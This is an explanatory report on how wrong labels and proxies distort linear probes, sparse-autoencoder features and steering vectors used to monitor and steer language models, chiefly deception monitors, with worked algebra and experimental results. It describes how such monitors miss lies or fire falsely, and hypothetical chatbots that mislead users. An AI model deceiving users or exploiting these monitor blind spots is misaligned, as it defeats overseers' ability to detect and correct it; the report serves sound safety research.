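# How labelling errors in probes and features affect AI safety monitoring and steering

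## What a labelled direction is, and where its label can go wrong

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called the activation for that token at that layer. Some properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, show up in activations clearly enough for a very simple calculation to detect them. Developers therefore look for the pattern that goes with, for example, deception, and label it "deception". They then use it to raise an alarm when the pattern appears, or they strengthen or weaken it to change what the model writes, and both uses depend on the label being correct.

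### Activations and directions

An activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. We project the activation onto the direction by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. The score is s = w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the direction and b is a constant that shifts every score equally.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that models represent meaningful concepts as directions. It adds a second hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If so, a score along one concept's direction also picks up a little of other concepts.

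Information in these models flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the model cannot yet distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar". But a chatbot's reply comes after the user's request, so the activations on the reply can contain the information that the user asked for fiction, for example. A given direction may or may not use that information.

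### Directions from labelled examples

Researchers usually start with texts that people or another language model have given one of two example labels, such as "deceptive" or "honest". They run the texts through the model they are studying, store its activations and fit a linear probe to them. The probe is a simple classifier whose weights are the direction, and fitting it does not change the model.

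Logistic regression repeatedly adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over the training texts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a work on catching sabotage and lies with probes, sets the label y to +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise, and uses the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)). The loss is close to zero when the score s is far from zero and has the same sign as the label. A falsehood with a score of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, and one with a score of −3 has a loss of about 3.05. Examples whose scores have the opposite sign to their labels influence the adjustments most, and a mislabelled text is often one of these examples.

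The difference between class means needs no such fitting. It is the average activation on the deceptive examples minus the average on the honest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, uses this method as a baseline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) obtains "refusal" directions the same way, from prompts a model should decline and prompts it should answer.

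Logistic regression and the difference between means can disagree even when all the labels are right. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated property are not quite at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated property because the tilt separates the classes more cleanly. The difference between means does not tilt, because the property is equally common in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. The tilt helps with classifying more data of the same kind, but it is an error if the goal is to find the direction along which the model represents truth. If the property is more common in one class, it no longer cancels in the subtraction, and logistic regression can lower its loss by using it.

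### Features without labels

With a probe, the developer has to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Each entry in the long list is a feature, with an activation strength f and a direction d of its own. The rebuilt activation is a constant plus the active directions, each multiplied by its strength:

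x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. It uses no labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind with up to about 34 million features. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to see an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

There are millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use language models instead. They run ten million tokens of text through the model and the SAE and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and ask what the excerpts have in common. Given excerpts such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle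 back", the language model wrote a description about words for movement, often a return. A scoring model then gets the description and a mix of excerpts, and has to pick out those where the feature is active.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that this procedure has no true description to compare the generated one with. Language models both write the description and score it.

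### Raising alarms and counting errors

To use a probe's score as an alarm, someone has to set a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for Google's model. When Gemini processes a user's request, the probe scores activations that the model computes anyway. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues as usual. A text has many tokens, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule takes the average. Others use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens, so that one harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless text can still produce a high score.

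The table gives invented counts for a "deception" monitor and 1,000 replies.

| Example label | Monitor fires | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 80 of the 100 deceptive replies, so its recall is 80%, and the other 20 are misses. It also fires on 45 of the 900 honest replies. These are false alarms, and the false-positive rate is 5%. The base rate, which is how common deception is in the traffic, is 10% here. If deception were rarer and the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

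Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Researchers who want a single measure that does not depend on the threshold use the AUROC. With 100 deceptive replies and 900 honest ones, there are 90,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deceptive reply scores higher, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that deceptive replies tend to score lower than honest ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold is sensible, and it does not measure the base rate.

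All of these measures depend on the example labels being correct. The row marked "Deceptive" contains the replies that somebody labelled deceptive, so it may include some that weren't deceptive and leave out some that were.

### Steering

Developers can also change the activations, which is called steering. Joad and colleagues steer with a direction r of length one. They either add a multiple of it to the activation x, which pushes the model towards the named behaviour with strength α (x′ = x + αr), or remove it, which makes the activation's projection onto r zero (x′ = x − (x · r)r). Developers can instead use an SAE to set a feature to a chosen strength. Jørgensen and Hansen replace the feature's value, rebuild the activation, and add back the part of the original that the SAE failed to reproduce.

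None of these operations uses the label. If the direction labelled "deception" is also involved in writing fiction, a developer who removes it to make a chatbot more honest may also make the chatbot write worse stories. An unintended change in behaviour like this is called an off-target effect.

### A wrong example label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story whose narrator lies. The chatbot writes about a bookkeeper who assures his sister that he never touched the family savings, though the reader can work out that he did. A "deception" monitor scores the reply and flags it. This is a false alarm, because the user got the story she wanted and was not misled, but the score doesn't show what caused it.

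Perhaps the training data contained similar stories labelled "deceptive". That can easily happen if the labelling follows a rule, such as calling a text deceptive when a statement in it contradicts facts given earlier, as the bookkeeper's denial does.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that deception is hard to label even with careful rules. Calling a reply strategically deceptive means claiming that the model is trying to make someone believe something false to achieve some goal, and its beliefs and aims are hard to establish. Knowingly writing something false is not enough, since fiction writers do so and expect readers to know it. In one example from MASK, a published honesty test, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. A reassuring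 answer is dishonest under MASK's procedure because it contradicts the facts in the instructions, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model is trying to fool anybody.

Labelling falsehoods, as *Telling FIBS* does, may not remove the difficulty. Smith and colleagues consider targeting statements that the model believes to be false, and expect much of the difficulty to return because it is unclear whether a sentence in a work of fiction should count as false. The label on the bookkeeper's story is wrong if a developer wants to find attempts to mislead the user. A developer who wants to find every untrue sentence can defend it, though "deception" is then a poor name for the direction.

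Wrong labels also make test results unreliable. If the same rule labels the test set, the bookkeeper's story appears in the "Deceptive" row of the table, and the false alarm counts as a correct detection.

### Right labels, wrong direction name

Now suppose that every label is correct. The deceptive examples come from conversations in which a chatbot plays a salesman and really misleads the customer. The honest examples are answers to factual questions. Role-play then appears in all of the deceptive examples and none of the honest ones. This makes it a proxy for deception, meaning that it accompanies deception in the training data but is not itself deception.

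As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for misleading the user and the second for role-play. The honest training examples sit at (0, 0) and the deceptive ones at (1, 1). The difference between the means is (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the two numbers. The bookkeeper's story, which is role-play that misleads nobody, sits at (0, 1) and scores 1. A plain lie to the user without role-play sits at (1, 0) and also scores 1. At any threshold, the monitor treats the harmless story and the lie alike, even though it separates its training examples perfectly. The direction (0, 1), which measures only role-play, would also separate the training examples perfectly. Real activations don't have named axes, so nobody can tell from the monitor's weights which concepts it measures.

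*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that when the property of interest correlates with others, the boundary between the classes need not be perpendicular to that property's direction. Marks and Tegmark suspected a similar problem in earlier "truth" probes. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and "The city of Paris is in France" is true, so a probe could score the association instead of the truth. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though it contains the same associated words, so they included negated statements in some of their training sets.

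Hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen because they look harmful, can help against a proxy, but rechecking the labels does not. The bookkeeper's story, labelled "honest", would be one such example. Kramár and colleagues include hard negatives when they train probes to detect cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems.

### A feature description that does not fit

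A developer who builds a monitor from an SAE feature doesn't have to train it on labelled examples, but she does have to trust the feature's description. For example, she might search the descriptions for "deception" and build the monitor on the feature that comes up.

The description may be too broad. If it is "deception" but the feature responds only to lies told by characters in fiction, the monitor flags the bookkeeper and misses a chatbot that lies to its user. The description may also be too narrow, such as "an assistant misleads a user" for a feature that responds to any kind of secrecy, including the bookkeeper's. Templeton and colleagues separate these two errors by asking whether the concept is present whenever the feature is active (specificity) and whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present (sensitivity). They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires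 an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. Finally, the description may be wrong because the excerpts given to the describing model happened to be about liars, while the feature responds to first-person confessional narration.

Even an accurate description can mislead the developer who uses it. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature correctly described as "text about lying" should be active on the bookkeeper's story, but a developer would be wrong to treat that activity as evidence that the chatbot is lying. For steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a description drawn from the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not match what the model does when someone turns that feature up.

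### A name that stops fitting

The name may also have been right when the developer chose it and become wrong later. Suppose a chatbot at first answers only questions about insurance. When it asserts something that it represents as false, it is misleading a customer, so "deception" is a fair name for the direction that picks this out. Then the company opens the chatbot to creative writing, and its inputs start to include cases like the bookkeeper. The labels and the direction stay the same, but there is now a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it receives in use.

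This overlaps with the proxy problem, since a shift often reveals a proxy. But a shift can also cause errors in a monitor that doesn't rely on a proxy. If the monitor uses the highest score of any token, a 2,000-token story has many more chances to cross the threshold than a 50-token insurance answer. A developer who set the threshold on short answers would then see more false alarms on long ones, even if the direction were faultless.

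The model can also change through further training, which alters its weights, so the same story produces different activations while the stored direction stays the same. SAEs often have a similar mismatch from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, used three SAEs in their experiments, and applied two of them to finished assistants even though those two came from the models as they were before assistant training.

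Example labels can go out of date in the same way. Smith and colleagues note that a deception test that works for one model may need checking by hand before anyone uses it on another, because models can interpret the same instructions differently. A prompt that led one chatbot to mislead its user may lead its successor to write an openly fictional scene. A developer who reuses the old label will then mislabel that scene as deceptive.

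## What the mathematics predicts about false alarms, misses and side effects

Random labelling errors do little damage to a probe's direction, but errors concentrated in one kind of text do much more. Some short algebra shows why and, under certain assumptions about the labelling, lets us calculate the damage.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a labeller sorts the training texts into two piles, "deceptive" and "honest". A share a of the "deceptive" pile is really honest, and a share b of the "honest" pile is really deceptive. Let D be the average activation on truly deceptive texts and H the average on truly honest ones. If the misplaced texts are typical of their true class, the piles have these averages:

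- "deceptive" pile: (1 − a)D + aH
- "honest" pile: bD + (1 − b)H

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − a − b)(D − H), the true difference between the class means multiplied by a single number. If 20% of each pile is mislabelled, that number is 0.6, so the arrow is 40% shorter but points in the same direction.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) starts from the same two mixtures and proves that any scoring rule with the best AUROC on the mislabelled data also has the best AUROC on correctly labelled data.

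The shorter arrow does not change how a monitor ranks texts, because every score shrinks by the same factor. Steering is also unaffected if the developer first scales the direction to length one, as Joad and colleagues do. But estimating the direction equally well takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many training texts, because chance variation in the two averages does not shrink along with the arrow. When a and b add up to 1, the two groups have the same average, so there is no direction to estimate.

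The shares a and b differ from the labeller's error rates, and confusing the two can cause large errors when deception is rare. If a labeller correctly tags all 100 deceptive texts in a dataset but also tags 5% of the 900 honest ones "deceptive", then 45 of the 145 texts tagged "deceptive" are honest, so a is 31%.

Logistic regression has no such guarantee. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that the classifier based on class averages is immune to random flips that hit both classes equally often. The paper contrasts this result with a counterexample by Long and Servedio that uses only three points in a plane. With correct labels, a straight line through the origin separates the classes perfectly. With any rate of random flipping above zero, logistic regression restricted to such lines does no better than guessing. This is a worst case built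 for the purpose, and only experiments with deliberately corrupted labels can show how much accuracy a typical probe loses.

### The cut-off moves

A logistic regression probe estimates the probability that the labeller would tag a text "deceptive", which differs from the probability that the text is deceptive. The obvious threshold of 50% therefore selects texts that the labeller would probably tag "deceptive".

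Let p be the chance that the labeller tags an honest text "deceptive", and q the chance that a deceptive text gets the tag "honest". These are error rates per true class, unlike a and b. If a text has a true probability t of being deceptive, it gets the tag "deceptive" with probability t(1 − q) + (1 − t)p. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, work out where this crosses one half:

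t = (½ − p) / (1 − p − q)

If the labeller tags 20% of honest texts "deceptive" and makes no other mistakes, the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The monitor then also flags some texts that are more likely honest than not, which means more false alarms. If the labeller instead tags 20% of deceptive texts "honest", the cut-off rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which means more misses. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5.

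A developer who knows the error rates can correct this by moving the cut-off on the tag probability to (1 − q + p)/2, which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training. A developer who has a set of replies she trusts to be honest can avoid the problem altogether by setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. Because the ranking has not changed, the wrong training labels no longer affect the threshold.

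The formula assumes that flips depend only on the true class and that the probe can learn the tag probability accurately. The second assumption can fail even when the flips are completely random. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, study linear discriminant analysis, which takes the difference between class means and adjusts it for how widely the data spread in each direction. In their example, 10% of cases belong to the rarer class and 30% of the labels in each class flip. Equal flip rates should leave the cut-off unchanged, but the boundary moves deep into the rarer class while keeping its direction.

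Their formula for unlimited training data gives an overall error of 8.6%, against 7.0% with perfect labels. Working out the two classes separately shows that recall on the rarer class drops from 46% to about 16%. If that class were deception, the monitor would miss about five lies in six, although the overall error would rise by only 1.6 percentage points.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The results so far hold only if mislabelled texts are typical of their true class. The story about the lying bookkeeper is not a typical honest text, and a rule that labels it "deceptive" will give every story like it the same label.

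In the toy model with two axes, deceit and role-play, a plain honest answer is at (0, 0), a plain lie at (2, 0) and an innocent story at (0, 2). Suppose a quarter of the "deceptive" pile is mislabelled and the rest are plain lies, while the other pile contains only plain honest answers. If the mislabelled quarter consists of plain honest answers, the difference between the means is (1.5, 0), which points in the right direction but is too short. If it consists of innocent stories, the difference is (1.5, 0.5), which is tilted 18 degrees towards role-play even though the number of errors is the same. More training data with the same pattern of errors will not correct the tilt.

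Cannings and colleagues show that labelling errors don't change which classification is best if, for each kind of text, the error rate is below one half and equal for both classes. The rate can vary from one kind of text to another. The condition fails for stories with lying narrators, where the labelling rule is wrong every time. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that the best possible classifier of any shape stays the same, and the errors may still tilt the boundary of a linear probe.

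The tilt can be worse even when every label is correct. If every deceptive example is also role-play, as with the chatbot salesman, the direction is (2, 2), and a plain lie and an innocent story both score 2 × 2 = 4. The training classes score 8 and 0, so a threshold halfway between them is also 4. A slightly lower threshold makes the monitor fire on every innocent story, and a slightly higher one makes it miss every plain lie.

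Most real training sets are less extreme. If a share r of the deceptive examples and a share s of the honest ones involve role-play, the direction is (2, 2(r − s)).

| Role-play among deceptive examples | Role-play among honest examples | Direction | Score of a plain lie | Score of an innocent story | Score of a lie told in role-play |
|---:|---:|:---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
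| 100% | 50% | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 100% | 100% | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | (2, −1) | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Hard negatives work by raising s, and the direction is clean once the shares are equal. Adding too many causes the opposite error. In the last row, role-play counts as evidence of honesty, so a real lie told in role-play scores half as much as a plain one.

Developers can only balance the properties they think of, however. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as properties that a difference of means can pick up, and warns that hidden imbalances can remain even after deliberate balancing.

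A probe trained to detect deceit can also respond to role-play, even when deceit alone is enough to separate the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In a four-point example, the first coordinate measures deceit and the second measures role-play, both relative to the centre of the data. Two deceptive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, 0), and two honest ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 0). Deceit alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1), which weights deceit and role-play equally, is just as accurate on these examples but has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it.

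The proof also applies to many ordinary probes. When some direction separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the maximum-margin solution as training continues. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a separating direction nearly always exists.

### Steering along a mixed direction

A developer who wants less deception might subtract the direction (2, 2) from the model's activations, which lowers deceit and role-play by the same amount. A plain lie at (2, 0) moves to (0, −2), so the deceit is gone, but an innocent story at (0, 2) moves to (−2, 0) and loses all its role-play. This unintended drop in role-play comes from the same flaw that makes the monitor fire on stories and miss plain lies.

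Removing the direction, so that every activation's projection onto it is zero, has a less obvious result:

- A lie told in role-play goes from (2, 2) to (0, 0).
- A plain lie goes from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and keeps half of its deceit.
- An innocent story goes from (0, 2) to (−1, 1), and loses half of its role-play.

The removal works perfectly in the first case, which is the only one that resembles the deceptive training examples. A developer who tests on similar examples will see no sign of the other two cases.

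Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probe's direction mixes two properties, projecting it out damages the property meant to be kept, and repeating the procedure can eventually erase both. In their experiments on text classifiers, the more strongly the unwanted concept correlated with the classifier's task, the more task information the removal destroyed, until the classifier was guessing.

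Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found something similar in a small Llama model that could not recognise contradictions. They built a steering direction from the difference between its successes and failures. But success on a contradiction problem nearly always meant answering "contradiction", and failure meant answering "entailment", so the direction mixed better reasoning with a preference for one answer. It raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to problems the model had been failing. But it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on problems the model already solved, because the model began to answer "contradiction" where there was none.

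The toy model is a poor guide to the size of side effects, though. In it, pushing along one direction changes the score on another by an amount that depends only on the angle between them, so steering towards thoroughness should affect how much a model discloses uncertainty just as steering towards disclosing uncertainty affects thoroughness. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such effects among 67 behaviours in three models. In one of these models, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with a clear effect both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

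A mixed direction is good reason to expect side effects, but they can also occur when two directions are at right angles. This is probably because the algebra describes the activation at the layer where the developer intervenes, and later layers then transform it nonlinearly.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Now suppose an accurate probe is tested on mislabelled replies. The probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports figures close to these, using a threshold set on unrelated chat. In this example, a quarter of the test replies labelled "deceptive" are honest.

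Smith and colleagues describe how that might happen. In an early version of one test, a user says that the right answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and asks the model to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter counts as deception if the model otherwise knows the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan, so it was hardly making a serious attempt to deceive.

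If the probe treats the mislabelled replies like any other honest ones, its apparent recall is

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 71.5%.

The probe appears to miss more than a quarter of all deception, although it has not got worse. The apparent false-positive rate is even more sensitive to labelling errors. If only 2% of the replies labelled honest are deceptive, it rises from 1% to 2.9%, because the probe correctly flags nearly all of those deceptive replies.

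Labelling errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that it equals (1 − a − b) times the true AUROC, plus (a + b)/2, where a and b are the fractions of wrong labels in the two piles. If a quarter of the "deceptive" pile is wrong and the other pile is clean, even a perfect probe scores only 0.875. So if developers believe that a quarter of those labels are wrong and a probe still scores 0.95, either fewer labels are wrong than they thought or the probe is reproducing the mistakes.

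Someone who knows a and b can also use these equations to recover the true recall, which here is (0.715 − 0.25 × 0.01)/0.75 = 95%. In practice, this requires rechecking a random sample from each labelled group by hand, which only helps if the checkers can tell which labels are correct.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that apparent recall depends on the base rate when the reference labels are imperfect, although recall measured against correct labels does not. With the earlier labeller, who tags 5% of honest replies "deceptive" and makes no other mistakes, the good probe's apparent recall is 90% if half of the test replies are deceptive, 66% if a tenth are, and 17% if one in a hundred is. The probe and the labeller are the same in each case, but as deception becomes rarer, honest replies make up a larger share of those labelled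 "deceptive".

All these figures understate the probe's performance because they assume that it rarely fires on the mislabelled replies. If it fires on a fraction f of them, its apparent recall is (1 − a) × recall + a × f, so wrong labels make recall look too high whenever f is higher than the true recall.

Labelling errors can easily make a probe look better than it is if the probe and the labels rely on the same proxy, such as role-play, for deception. Suppose a quarter of the replies labelled deceptive are innocent stories, and the probe catches only 60% of the truly deceptive replies but fires on every story. Its apparent recall is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 1 = 70%, ten points too high. The measured false-positive rate is also too low, because the stories that would have raised it are labelled deceptive.

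Smith and colleagues see a similar danger in taking labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a reply is labelled "deceptive" only when the model states an intent to deceive, any deception it doesn't put into words is labelled "honest". A probe that only detects talk about deceiving people could then get a perfect score, and the test would not distinguish it from a probe that detects deception itself.

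Labels and probes can also miss the same cases. Medical researchers face this problem when they judge one imperfect test against another. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test misses half of all patients but never raises a false alarm. If a new test detects 80% of patients, comparing it with the reference test gives the correct figure when the two tests' misses are unrelated. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Similarly, a probe that detects only clumsy lies would appear to catch a larger share of lies than it does if the labeller also recognised only clumsy ones.

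### When deception is rare

Even with a sound direction and correct test labels, most alarms can be false. Suppose the good probe monitors a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 95 of the deceptive replies but also fires on 1% of the 999,900 honest ones. That makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Better recall would hardly help. If the probe caught all 100 deceptive replies, the share of real alarms would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. What matters is the false-positive rate:

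| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this calculation for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught all twenty records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would respond to them.

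The base rate also changes what a probe's probabilities mean. A probe trained on equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies may give a reply a 50% chance of being deceptive. Where only one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, the same score means a chance of about 0.01%. The developer can't estimate the right base rate from the training set, because they chose how many examples of each kind to include.

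The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it assumes that both rates measured in the test also hold in real traffic. We can infer little about the false-positive rate on fiction from a 1% rate on ordinary chat. If 5% of the honest replies are stories, and the probe fires on 95% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false-positive rate is 5.7%, and the 9,999 false alarms become about 57,000.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson counted log records, and a single break-in leaves several, so a detector can miss most of these records and still catch the intruder. A chatbot that lies in ten replies gives the monitor ten chances to catch it, but the extra chances help much less if the probe consistently misses that kind of lie.

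A developer can also run a second check on everything the first one flags. A second check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would keep about 86 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first probe's false alarms come mostly from stories and the second check also responds to role-play, most of those false alarms will get through.

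## Experiments that corrupt or re-check the example labels

If the algebra is right, random labelling errors should mostly reduce the amount of useful training data, while systematic errors should rotate the learned direction. Some researchers have tested this by deliberately corrupting correct labels. Others have re-checked labels already in use and found many doubtful.

### Flipping labels on purpose

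Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets with two classes each. In one, the labels record whether a headline ran on the front page, and in another, whether one sentence implies the next. They randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in eleven steps, and left the test labels unchanged. For each dataset they trained two probes on activations from Google's model Gemma 2 9B. The first was ordinary logistic regression. For the second, they ran the activations through an SAE, picked the 128 features whose average strength differed most between the classes, and fitted logistic regression to those strengths.

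Averaged over the datasets, the SAE-based probe showed no meaningful advantage over ordinary logistic regression at any level of label flipping. The hope was that a probe with only 128 features would be less able to fit the flipped labels. An activation in this model has several thousand numbers, and there were only about a thousand training examples, so ordinary logistic regression can easily fit the flipped labels along with the correct ones. The SAE-based probe showed no meaningful advantage in Llama 3.1 8B either.

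In most of their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset by its AUROC on labelled examples kept out of training (validation data). They didn't do that here because a developer with bad training labels has equally bad validation labels. Suppose two methods differ by 0.05 in true AUROC. With 40% of the labels flipped, the expected difference on the validation data is only 0.01, because random flips pull both scores towards 0.5. With about 200 validation examples, chance typically shifts an AUROC by around 0.04. Part of that shift is common to both methods, but chance can still easily hide or reverse a gap of 0.01.

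The researchers had already run into this problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, describes their excitement when SAE-based probes won on some very noisy datasets. They had picked the winners by test-set score, which a developer could not do in practice. When they picked by validation score instead, they could not reliably find the better method, and they concluded that they had probably been right by chance.

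Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* reports the opposite for one task, detecting personal data in text, where SAE-based probes did better than other methods under label noise. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The result may still hold for that task, but the average over 113 datasets is a better guide for a developer starting on a new task.

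Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured how labelling errors affect the steering direction itself. For each of six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, they had 1,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair showing the behaviour. They computed the direction as the difference between the class means on 800 pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they swapped the labels in some of the training pairs.

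Algebraically, swapping the labels in 20% of the pairs should shrink the steering vector to 0.6 of its original length, and swapping 40% should shrink it to 0.2, without changing its direction. The experiment fits this well, since the vector shrank a lot and its direction hardly changed. Steering held up until about 20% of the pairs were wrong, then weakened clearly for most behaviours. The steering strength had been tuned on correct data and then kept fixed, so a shorter vector had a weaker effect. The paper points out that a developer who retunes the strength could be almost immune to this kind of error.

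Retuning does not help if the errors have a pattern. When Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, the direction turned towards that behaviour, and steering began to produce it. If the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions, the intended behaviour also became weaker. If the directions were similar, as for power and wealth, the effect on the intended behaviour was smaller and less consistent, and sometimes that behaviour grew stronger.

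They also tried replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre of the data. This undid most of the damage from swapped pairs and from behaviours with opposite directions, but worked less reliably when the behaviours were similar. It would probably also work less well on the story about the lying bookkeeper, since fiction about a liar is likely to be close to real lies in the data.

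### Errors made by labelling rules

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random label flips with the mistakes of an automatic rule. They trained BERT, an early and much smaller language model, to sort texts into categories. They adjusted the whole model during training, so the resulting classifiers are not probes. On news articles with four possible topics, making 70% of the training labels wrong lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

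Having four topics helps explain this result. The wrong labels were spread evenly over three topics, so each wrong topic got about 23% of the labels and the correct one, with 30%, was still the most common. With two classes, as in a deception monitor, 70% wrong labels would teach the model to swap the classes.

Zhu and colleagues then used news in Hausa and Yorùbá that simple rules had labelled. One rule assigned the category "Africa" to texts that named African countries or capitals. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, a smaller share than in the previous experiment. But the errors did much more harm, with accuracy up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

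The comparison is imperfect because the Hausa dataset has about 2,000 training texts and the English news dataset has 108,000, and multilingual BERT may simply be worse at Hausa. But Zhu and colleagues also measured the loss on each training text when they stopped training. With random flips, the wrongly labelled texts had clearly higher losses, and the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC above 0.9. When the rules supplied the labels, the separation was much poorer. The model was learning the rules' mistakes at about the same rate as the correct labels, presumably because those mistakes follow cues in the text, such as a mention of Nairobi, that the model can learn.

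This is a problem for methods that clean a dataset by looking for surprising labels. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of handling wrong labels, and when rules had produced those labels, the best method improved on plain training by less than 1.5%. Stopping training early did help, even though they chose the stopping point using a validation set with the same kinds of errors. It seems easier to tell when one model starts to memorise its training labels than to choose between two methods with similar scores.

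### Labels that fail a second look

Kantamneni and colleagues also found wrong labels that were already in one of their datasets, CoLA, which labels English sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". A logistic regression probe trained on CoLA rated some sentences labelled "grammatical" as highly likely to be ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement.

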